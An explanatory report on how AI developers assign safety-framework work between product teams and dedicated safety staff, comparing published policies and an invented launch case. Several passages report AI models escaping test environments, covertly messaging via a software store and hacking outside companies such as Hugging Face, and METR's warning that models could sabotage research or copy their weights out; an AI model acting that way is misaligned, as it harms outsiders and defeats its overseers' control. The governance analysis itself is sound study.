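# Who inside AI companies carries out safety frameworks: product teams or dedicated safety staff

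## What a safety framework requires and who could do the work

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous. The company tests new models for these abilities and promises stronger protections, or a halt, if a model has one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides the usual contents into four parts: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governance, which covers the arrangements that hold the company to its policy. Developers have no common standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each sets its own limit.

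METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy. The practice was voluntary at first but is now partly required by law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 act known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York has passed a comparable law, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes a third, whose main duties start in 2028.

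None of this specifies who inside the company does the work. The California statute requires "internal governance practices" but leaves their design to the developer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice in *Trust but Verify*. In their reading, legislators trusted companies to design and run their own risk management because the companies hold much of the expertise, and gave public bodies the means to verify the results.

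### The jobs

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a new model on the 22nd of the month. On the 1st, an engineer finds that the model has scored just above the company's alert mark on one of three biology tests and just below it on the other two. Under the company's framework, a model crosses the threshold if it can substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Several real developers use similar wording. The model may have crossed this threshold, and the company's researchers have already been using it in their daily work for five weeks.

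Long before the 1st, somebody had to describe who might misuse a model, for what purpose, and which steps those people cannot manage today. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats subject expertise as paramount here, so for biology the job needs people who know laboratory work. Somebody then had to turn the description into tests and run them. Testing well takes effort because a model can look less capable than it is if it refuses a question or lacks the right tools. METR records that Anthropic and OpenAI therefore commit to testing versions of their models that rarely or never refuse.

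If the model has a dangerous ability, the company needs safeguards. Engineers can train the model to decline dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with a filter, or restrict access. Protecting the weights, the numbers that training produces, is a separate job, because a thief who copies them has the model without the filter. A poorly secured dangerous model is therefore a risk even if the company never releases it.

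The launch decision comes next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which gathers evidence about how likely and how bad a harm would be, from risk evaluation, in which somebody judges whether the risk is acceptable. The three biology scores are part of the analysis and do not determine what should happen on the 22nd. The California statute requires a developer to review its assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use as well as before release. In the invented case, the company decided on internal use five weeks ago, before anybody had run the biology tests.

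After release, somebody has to watch how people use the model, deal with incidents and report them. Developers in California have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The largest developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

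### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue over which team should be responsible for safety often mean different things by "responsible". It can mean doing a task, answering for the result, approving the work, or checking it afterwards.

The engineer who runs the biology tests on the 1st of the month is doing the task. The head of the model programme may be the risk owner, the named person who must answer for keeping the biology risk within the agreed limit. If the tests were poor and the model later helps somebody grow a pathogen, the risk owner has to explain why, even if someone else ran the tests. The chief executive may be the approver, who can refuse the launch on the 21st. An auditor who reviews the test logs in the autumn is checking afterwards, too late to stop this launch but in a position to improve the next one. The yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from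 2028 are checks of this kind.

The most damaging confusion is between approving work and answering for it. Suppose a safety reviewer signs a form. The head of the programme may take the signature to mean that the reviewer now answers for the biology risk, while the reviewer meant only that the tests had taken place. Each can then believe in good faith that the other is looking after the risk. Many firms assign work on a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), which makes this confusion easier because "accountable" commonly covers both the person who signs off the work and the person who answers for it.

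The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibilities a little differently. As METR quotes it, signatories must assign oversight of the risk process, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and assurance that the measures are adequate. Ownership includes both managing a risk and running the process that assesses it, so it combines doing the work with answering for it. Approval is not a separate category. The code lists the levels of a company that should share these duties, from the board down to "relevant operational teams", and lets each signatory decide how to allocate them. A developer could therefore comply whether its product and research teams did nearly all of the work or very little of it.

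### Line and staff

Management writers describe this choice with two old terms borrowed from armies, "line" and "staff". The line is the chain of command that makes and delivers what the organisation exists to produce. The staff are specialists who advise, support or control the line, such as lawyers, accountants and personnel departments. A line manager can order work to start or stop, but a staff specialist usually cannot, although a company may give one a narrow power of command, such as a lawyer's right to block a contract.

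At an AI developer, the line includes the researchers who train models, the engineers who run the computing clusters and the product teams that turn a model into a service. Dedicated safety staff are people whose main job is to assess or reduce risk. The two groups overlap, because a safety specialist who builds the misuse filter is making part of the product, which is ordinarily line work. Some specialists are also embedded in a line team and may or may not report to its manager. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to which group someone belongs to, and it is more useful to ask who sets that person's priorities in the week before a launch.

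### Risk before there is a product

Most line staff at AI developers belong to neither the "product teams" nor the "safety teams" that discussions of this subject often contrast. Product teams typically start working with a model late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

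METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned in January 2025 that a capable model could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while staff were using it, or even during training, and that tests timed for release would catch none of this. Events in summer 2026 bore out a narrower version of this forecast. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the sealed environment meant to hold them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards of its commercial products for the test, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The incident harmed outsiders without any product launch. A rule that made product teams responsible for safety would not have covered it, because the people who could have prevented it worked in research,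 testing and infrastructure.

Governments have begun to reach the same conclusion. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, cites dozens of recent escapes from test environments and reports that the state's advisers recommend independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The Governor is arguing for new state powers, so his account of the danger is not neutral, but the OpenAI case alone shows that starting at release is too late.

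Biology is somewhat different. Most of the danger there comes from people misusing a released model, so the product team's filter and access rules matter a great deal. But a thief could have taken the weights at any time in the five weeks before the 1st.

### Three weeks, job by job

The table gives each job in the invented case to line teams and then to dedicated safety staff. Real companies mix the columns.

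| Job | If line teams do it | If dedicated safety staff do it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the threat | Researchers on the training team write it, with a biologist on contract | The safety department's own biosecurity specialists write it |
| Testing capabilities | The training team runs the biology tests along with its other tests | A separate evaluation team takes a copy of the model and tests it |
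| Building safeguards | Training researchers teach the model to refuse; product engineers build the filter | A safeguards team builds the filter and passes it to product engineers to install |
| Securing weights | The infrastructure team tightens access to its own clusters | Security specialists set the access rules and check that infrastructure engineers follow them |
| Making the launch decision | The head of the model programme decides, after reading the scores | The head of safety decides, or holds a veto |
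| Monitoring use | The product team's operations group watches for misuse | Misuse investigators watch, using data from the product team |
| Handling incidents | The engineer on call leads and can switch the service off | A safety lead takes charge and asks the engineer on call to act |
| Reporting | The programme's manager drafts the reports | Safety and compliance staff draft them from what the line tells them |

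Details can be lost when work passes between any two of these jobs. The biologist who described the threat was worried about a novice who gets stuck while growing a virus. The tester used written exam questions because those were ready. The exam scores may then be a poor measure of the danger the biologist had in mind, and neither the biologist nor the tester will notice unless they talk.

The engineer decides to run the tests again before telling anyone, which takes four days. During that time, the infrastructure team keeps protecting the weights at the level meant for a weaker model, and the product team assumes from the silence that the model passed. This can happen whether product teams or dedicated safety staff run the tests. A separate evaluation team adds another problem, because it tested a copy it received the previous month and the training team has kept training the model since.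 Unless somebody compares version numbers, the company will release a model whose biology capabilities nobody has tested.

Line teams that test their own model avoid testing an outdated copy, but the engineer with the doubtful score reports to the manager who promised a release on the 22nd. If the model scores above the threshold on one test in three, it is easy to describe the results as "broadly below threshold". If the chief executive, who approves the release, sees only a one-page summary, that phrase may be all they see of the results.

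Safeguards also involve a handover between teams. By the 15th, the safeguards team has a filter that works on the company's chat service. The release also includes an interface that lets business customers connect their own software, and it runs on different servers. Product engineers assume the filter covers both routes, but the safeguards team doesn't know the second exists. If the product engineers had built the filter themselves, they would have known about every route, but they would have needed a specialist to tell them which laboratory questions are dangerous and which ones any biology student asks.

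In two real cases from 2026, the later handovers failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, people at OpenAI noticed in May that models under test had reached the internet and were using a software store as a message board. The company closed off the access, but the models found other ways through. When their traffic caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or what it meant, and the breach followed within days. Metz and Stone quote OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The group that had the warning was not the group that handled the outage, but this does not show that a different department should have been responsible for both, since the warning could also have failed to reach the right people within a single large team.

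At Anthropic, the gap was between the company and a contractor. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), an outside firm set up the test environments, and what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's models, told to attack fictional targets, hacked three real companies. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic learned of it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

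Reporting depends on all the earlier steps. If a support agent in the invented company files a strange complaint as a billing matter, the legal deadline for reporting may start running before anyone who knows about the deadline hears of the complaint.

There are three main positions on how a developer should divide this work. The first would make the product teams that build and ship models do the work and answer for it, because they know the system and control the schedule. The second would give the work to dedicated safety staff, who have the specialist knowledge and no launch date to meet. The third, which risk managers call the three lines model, would keep the product teams responsible for the risk, have safety staff support and challenge them, and have auditors check both.

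## How AI developers assign the work in their published policies

The largest developers' published policies don't exactly match any of these three positions. In most of them, specialists assess the risk, a few senior executives decide whether it is acceptable, and the board oversees the executives. The policies contain much less about who is accountable for each risk or what the teams that build and ship models must do.

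Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so an arrangement in another company's 2025 document may no longer hold.

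### Who does the analysis

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Under version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the people who approve it receive their comments along with it.

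The policy does not name the experts' teams. The most specific public list is two years old and comes from Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024):

- The Frontier Red Team described threats and tested capabilities.
- Trust and Safety developed safeguards against misuse of released models.
- Security and Compliance handled security safeguards and risk management.
- Alignment Science tested models for signs that they might act against their developers' intentions, and tried to find faults in the company's own assessments.
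- A separate policy team drafted the rules, checked that the company followed them and coordinated the work.

The five groups Anthropic listed are all dedicated safety or security staff, with no product teams or teams that train models. However, the list was part of a recruitment notice, and Anthropic presented the groups as examples. The same announcement advertised a new post, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate "the many teams" needed to comply.

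At least one of these assignments seems to have lasted. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in 2026. According to the filing, the Frontier Red Team still analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. This suggests that the existing security staff could not do everything the company needed, and that product teams had some of the missing skills. An accurate list of specialist teams can therefore give a poor idea of who does most of the work.

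OpenAI centres the analysis on its Safety Advisory Group, which it describes as a cross-functional group of company leaders. Staff develop or adopt tests for each dangerous ability and report the results to the group. If a model crosses a threshold, they also report on the safeguards. The group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. If the invented company in the previous section had such a group, experts who had seen the engineer's three biology scores would have to accept the phrase "broadly below threshold" before the one-page summary reached the chief executive.

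Deadlines in a policy can also lower the quality of the specialists' work. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company concluded that the short interval had pushed teams towards frequent testing rather than better testing, and extended it to six months.

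### Who approves

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, must both approve a Risk Report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that has the right to elect a majority of the board. The board and the Trust therefore ordinarily receive the report after management has approved it.

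The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company may argue that its models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose much of the same danger. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The extra step makes sense because any developer in a race can make this argument, and it becomes more tempting as competitors advance. But the policy gives no test for what counts as a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation. The officer therefore has a large say in when the exception applies, despite being one of the two people whose authority it limits.

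Risk Reports are also separate from launch decisions. Anthropic does not publish a report with each new model, although it promises a shorter analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Individual launches fall under the officer's general duty to approve development and deployment decisions.

Internal use gets less attention in advance. A Risk Report must cover a model that only staff are using if Anthropic determines that the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against the company or by automating research. Biological risk alone does not trigger this requirement. If Anthropic starts using a qualifying model between two reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Before then, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that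 the risks are significantly greater than any it has publicly analysed. The board may therefore not hear the full reasoning until staff have used the model for weeks.

OpenAI's advisory group has less formal power than Anthropic's officer. It makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. An appendix to the Preparedness Framework says that leadership may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The advisory group cannot stop a launch, but it can influence one through the quality of its evidence or because overruling it would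 be embarrassing.

The Frontier Governance Framework keeps the advisory group but is vaguer than the Preparedness Framework about who decides. It says a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and that the group's recommendations and outside experts' views inform the written justification. The section on allocating responsibility takes up one page of twenty. The newer framework also covers smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so dangers between those two levels may fall outside the document that describes the decision process in detail.

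Google DeepMind assigns safety approvals to councils. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result set somewhat below the dangerous level. One or more corporate bodies then review and approve the plan. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. If a model has reached a dangerous level, the company will make it generally available only after the appropriate body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

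A council brings more kinds of knowledge to a decision than one officer can, but makes it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. The framework does not specify which council handles which plan, so an outsider cannot tell from the text whose approval a given model needed.

The frameworks that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published in February 2025 all assign the decision to senior management. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, receive the assessments with a recommendation and make the final decision. At Amazon, the team that runs the tests reports any model above a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that developed it. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before release. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for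 more testing or require more safeguards.

None of these arrangements prevents a chief executive from being more cautious than the policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented such steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause where its policy did not require it to. The delay shows that the company's leadership can override its own schedule, which many doubt any AI developer would do. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because the decision did not depend on the framework and the chief executive could also have chosen not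 to delay.

Sharma, who serves on an international committee for AI standards, thinks a delay that the chief executive opposes is the harder test. He asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust, and who ensures that the required approvals come before the launch. He recommends that boards write down who can impose a pause and who can override it, and that the finance chief work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's policy makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer joint approvers but has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

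### An officer from the research side

Version 3.4 gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six duties:

1. Proposing changes to the policy when needed.
2. Approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments.
3. Reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.
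5. Receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy.
6. Making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it.

The officer has several responsibilities that the previous section separated. He or she is accountable for the policy's implementation, approves decisions made under it and helps check whether people have followed it. When something goes wrong, a single officer is easier to identify than the responsible member of a set of councils. But the officer also has to judge complaints about a process that he or she runs.

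The post's duties are those of dedicated safety staff, but Anthropic has given it to two senior executives who were also running a large part of its technical work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was chief technology officer while he oversaw the first year of the policy. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, and Anthropic has announced no successor.

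This has practical benefits. A chief scientist can read a test report without having it explained, and can tell whether a weak score reflects a weak model or a careless test. If the testers need computing time that a research team is using, the chief scientist is senior enough to get it for them. Amodei would also find it awkward to dismiss a co-founder's objection, whereas a compliance manager three levels down might never get to raise one with the chief executive.

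The drawback is that a chief science officer who refuses to approve a model delays his or her own department's research. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, so the officer is also one of the company's controlling owners and has a financial interest in the decision. It would take evidence beyond the officer's job title to establish whether such a person judges risk worse than an outsider would.

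In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Kaplan, whom Anthropic had appointed to carry out the policy, defended the change to *Time* magazine. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's published reasoning is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. A safety specialist with no research to protect could sincerely hold that view, but it also suits a company competing with other developers.

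Google DeepMind has made a similar choice. Its April 2025 post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* names Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, as leader of the AGI Safety Council. The Responsibility and Safety Council had two chairs, the chief operating officer and a senior director for responsibility. As co-chairs, the specialist and the executive had equal rank on the council, although the executive was more senior in the company.

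The officer's background matters more because so much depends on judgement. Anthropic's early policy relied more on tests chosen in advance. The October 2024 version replaced them with a broader argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that safeguards would now depend on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan. Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism by saying that fixed tests go out of date quickly and can both miss new dangers and raise false alarms. Both points are sound, but better tests help only if the people reading the results are willing to act on unwelcome ones.

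Events in autumn 2026 showed how much room for judgement Anthropic's policy leaves. One of its thresholds is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in a document about its newest model, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's general rate of progress. METR, an outside testing organisation, had already expressed doubts about an earlier assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those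 models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt internal controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff, from getting around the rules on how their company's models may be used. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own, but the recommendation is hard to reconcile with an approval process in which the chief executive and a top technical leader have the final word.

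### Who answers for each risk

An officer responsible for a whole policy has different duties from a risk owner. If the invented company's model helps somebody grow a virus, the officer can truthfully say that the company completed every step, but the owner of the biology risk would have to explain why those steps were not enough.

xAI comes closest to naming such owners. Its risk management framework of August 2025 provides for a risk owner in each main area, with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples, who is to work actively on reducing that risk. The framework does not publish the owners' names or ranks, or explain what they could refuse. A junior owner with no control over the schedule would have a title and little else.

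OpenAI's leadership accepts the remaining risk when it approves a deployment, so the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for all the risks. This makes responsibility clear and gives it to someone with the power to act. But a chief executive also answers for revenue, hiring and the rest of the business, and is unlikely to notice that a biology filter does not cover one of the company's servers. Amazon's rule on reporting bad news has some of the same clarity, because the head of the model's own development team must receive the report and cannot later claim not to have known.

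### Who checks

Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for checking compliance. Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter, even on complaints it found baseless. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

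Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with most of the rest. Until July 2026, it promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Wide readership is a check because a tester who finds a doubtful result missing from the final report can object. This check works only if the readers include the people who ran the tests, and the policy does not specify which employees receive the full report.

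About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to procedure, so the firm could confirm that experts wrote the report and that the right two people approved it, without itself judging whether the assessment was correct. Outside experts examine the substance of Risk Reports under separate rules, which require a review only in certain cases or when the Trust asks for one.

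The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The drug industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before sale, but both directors are part-time and have to rely heavily on what management and staff tell them.

Other developers' published policies describe less extensive checks. OpenAI lets employees raise concerns about breaches and request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Microsoft places its framework under the company's ordinary internal audit and board oversight, which is unusual among AI developers because the auditors already exist and have other work. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework. The council can also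 approve response plans, so its reviews may cover its own decisions.

### What product teams must do

Most of these policies assign little to product teams by name. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals need "collaboration (and in some cases sacrifices) from multiple parts of the company" and can conflict with commercial priorities. In response, it publishes a roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and publicly grades itself on them. The goals are not binding commitments, and the policy does not specify which teams must make the sacrifices. The officer's review of major contracts is one of the few parts of the policy that apply directly to the commercial side. In principle, that review would cover a salesperson's promise to give a customer a version of the model without the usual filter.

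OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework involves ordinary staff mainly when something goes wrong. The company lists support tickets, user feedback and employee reports among the ways it may learn of an incident, and it has a plan for deciding how serious the incident is and which teams to notify. This process would help the invented company's support agent, who filed a strange complaint as a billing matter, only if someone had trained the agent to recognise a possible safety incident.

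Meta and NVIDIA give the teams that build the models a more definite role. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the relevant research or product teams review the assessment of remaining risk, joined by reviewers from other disciplines where needed, before the leadership team decides. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models, sorts its models by risk. Engineering teams document the test results for lower-risk models, while the riskiest ones require a detailed assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. That leader is a line manager, so NVIDIA's rule comes close to making those who build the product answer for it. To balance this, separate risk teams have authority to intervene in development schedules and launches.

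The table compares the arrangements. "None named" means that the policy doesn't assign the job to a particular post or team, though the company may have done so internally.

| Company and version | Does the analysis | Approves | Answers for the risk | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal subject experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | The officer, for the policy as a whole | Board, Trust, yearly outside review of procedure |
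| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff who test models and build safeguards, reporting to the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, on the group's advice | Chief executive or delegate | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None named | One or more review councils | None named | AGI Safety Council |
| Meta, February 2025 | None named; research or product teams review the result | A leadership team | None named | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed |
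| Microsoft, February 2025 | None named | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | None named for each risk | Internal audit and the board |
| Amazon, February 2025 | An evaluation team | Senior leadership | None named for each risk | Company-wide responsible AI programme |
| xAI, August 2025 | None named | None named | A risk owner for each main area | Reports from staff |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Engineering teams | Business unit leader, for the riskiest models | None named for each risk | Separate risk teams |

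### Grading the texts

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the policies more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and applied them to twelve companies' frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process.

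The governance criteria cover many of the questions raised here, including whether a company has clearly defined owners for every important risk, a management committee for risk, fixed rules for launch decisions, an executive risk officer, people whose job is to challenge management, internal auditors and a board committee. Separating these is useful because a company can do well on one kind of responsibility and badly on another. For example, Anthropic has an executive officer for its policy but names no risk owner for biology, while xAI provides for risk owners but has no comparable officer.

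Overall scores were low, from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. Some of the shortfall reflects the standard that Stelling and colleagues chose. Nuclear power and aviation had decades of accidents and regulation to develop their methods, whereas AI developers wrote most of these documents within two years. But a developer could still improve a great deal by adopting practices its competitors already use.

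The scores cover only what companies published, so they leave out detailed charts of risk owners that a developer keeps private and can reward published charts that nobody uses. They are also based on the 2025 texts, written before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's late tests and weak techniques in 2024 became public because the company compared its conduct with its policy and published the result. Someone grading the policy alone would have seen a clear three-month rule but not that the company had missed it.

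## The case for making the teams that build and ship models responsible

Published frameworks list few duties for the teams that build and ship models. Some people argue that these teams should instead do most of the safety work and answer for the results. That responsibility has to cover research and infrastructure teams as well as product teams, since the Hugging Face breach happened without a product launch.

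The first argument is that product teams know their systems better. In the invented company, the safeguards team missed the second route to the model because people outside the product team had no occasion to learn about it, while product engineers worked with it every day.

Line teams can also fix the problems they find. A product engineer who thinks a filter is too weak can start fixing it that afternoon, while a safety reviewer has to persuade somebody else to do it. The training team also chooses the scientific papers in the training data long before a reviewer tests the finished model. Leaving out papers on dangerous viruses is fairly easy at that stage, but removing the knowledge later may take another round of training.

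The remaining argument is that a safety department can make everyone else feel less responsible for safety, since they have some reason to assume the department is handling it. An engineer who gets a doubtful test score can forward it and go back to work. If the engineer's own team had to explain any harm, the team would have to deal with the score itself.

### The Robens principle

The best-known version of this idea comes from a review of safety and health in British workplaces. The government commissioned it in 1970 from a committee under Lord Robens, who ran the nationalised coal industry. Each year, about 1,000 people were dying at work and about half a million were being injured. In its 1972 report, which Payne (2018) reproduces in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the committee concluded that Britain had too much safety law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets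 of detailed rules had led people to see safety as something outside agencies impose. The committee placed the primary responsibility for safety on "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

It had some evidence that outside rules did not address the causes of most accidents. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. Only 50 involved a clear breach of a regulation. Most came from working habits, untidy sites and human error, which more regulations would not have changed.

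The committee wanted safety to be a normal management function within a firm, like production or marketing. Line managers would be responsible for safe working, in an unbroken chain from the shop-floor supervisor to a named director. In the firms it studied, this chain usually broke in middle management. The committee saw an important role for specialist safety officers, but as advisers to managers, much like personnel officers. It declined to recommend requiring every large firm to appoint one, partly because a compulsory appointment can lead other people to act as though they have less responsibility themselves.

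The principle applies imperfectly to AI developers. The committee was mainly comparing firms with the state, so its conclusions are only indirect evidence about how a firm should divide work between managers and specialists. Factory workers also have a personal stake in safety that AI engineers mostly lack, because a worker who removes a machine guard may lose a finger. If somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be strangers to the people who trained it.

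Another difficulty is that few people ever experience a serious accident. The committee thought this led to apathy, which it blamed for most accidents, a diagnosis that critics disputed. An AI engineer could help release twenty models without seeing a catastrophe and conclude that the tests are a formality. The committee said firms must deliberately cultivate safety awareness. One firm it visited paid new employees a bonus for passing a safety test and held monthly safety meetings in every department. The firm's accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's, though the committee had picked it out as a good example.

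### Security champions

Software companies have tried something similar with security. Developers often resent having a central team inspect their programs from outside. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions* (Beckers, Martin and Ozmore, 2019) quotes a product manager who compares security staff to "helicopter parents" because they fly in, tell the team to do things differently and fly off, leaving others to work out how.

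Many companies have therefore moved routine security work into their development teams, an approach called DevSecOps (development, security and operations). Developers run automated tests that the security team used to run. According to *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), the security team then moves into a governance role, tracking, for example, how quickly each development team fixes weaknesses.

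Development teams that work this way often include a "security champion", a developer who pays special attention to security and links the team to the central specialists. The champion usually has more security training than anyone else on the team. Advice is easier to accept from a fellow developer, and *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of earlier research, reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider who is holding them up. Champions also help when security specialists are scarce. OWASP's *Security Champions*, a guide from a nonprofit that promotes software security, describes a company with more than 15 development teams that could not put a specialist in each one and trained champions instead.

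An AI developer could do the same. A champion on the invented company's training team would need to know that written exam questions are a poor test of whether a novice can get past a problem in the laboratory, and whom to call about it, but would not need to be a virologist. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, outlines a scheme that would assign safety work to each stage of a model's development, as DevSecOps does. It recommends that developers start with a simple list of the kinds of work they need to cover, and build the detailed stage-by-stage scheme for later use.

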